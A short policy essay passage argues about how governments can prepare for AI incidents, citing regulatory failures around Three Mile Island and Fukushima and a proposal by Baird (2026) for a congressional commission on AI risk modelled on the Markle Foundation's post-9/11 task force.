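Rules written before an accident can miss the risks that turn out to matter. Before Three Mile Island, American regulators concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the accident began with a small leak through a valve. California defined a critical safety incident before the Hugging Face break-in, and state officials later judged that the break-in did not meet the definition. Correcting a mistaken rule can also be expensive, as it was for the owners of half-built reactors.

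These examples are stronger evidence against detailed technical rules than against other kinds of preparation. Governments can require developers to keep logs, and give investigators the right to ask for them, without predicting how an AI system will fail. The European Union's existing powers let it question OpenAI without a new law.

Institutions set up before a disaster can still decay or prove useless, as Japan's nuclear regulators did before Fukushima. An investigation board with little to investigate is also vulnerable to budget cuts.

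An easier way to prepare is to have a plan ready. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) gives the example of a task force that the Markle Foundation set up on its own after the attacks of 11 September. Within six months, the task force had drafted a plan for intelligence agencies to share information. The 9/11 Commission later drew on the plan, and Congress put its ideas into law. Baird, who ran the foundation at the time, wants Congress to create an AI commission that would produce its first report within six months.

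A written plan takes little effort and commits nobody to act, which is both an advantage and a weakness. The Cyber Safety Review Board, for example, was disbanded even though a draft law was ready.
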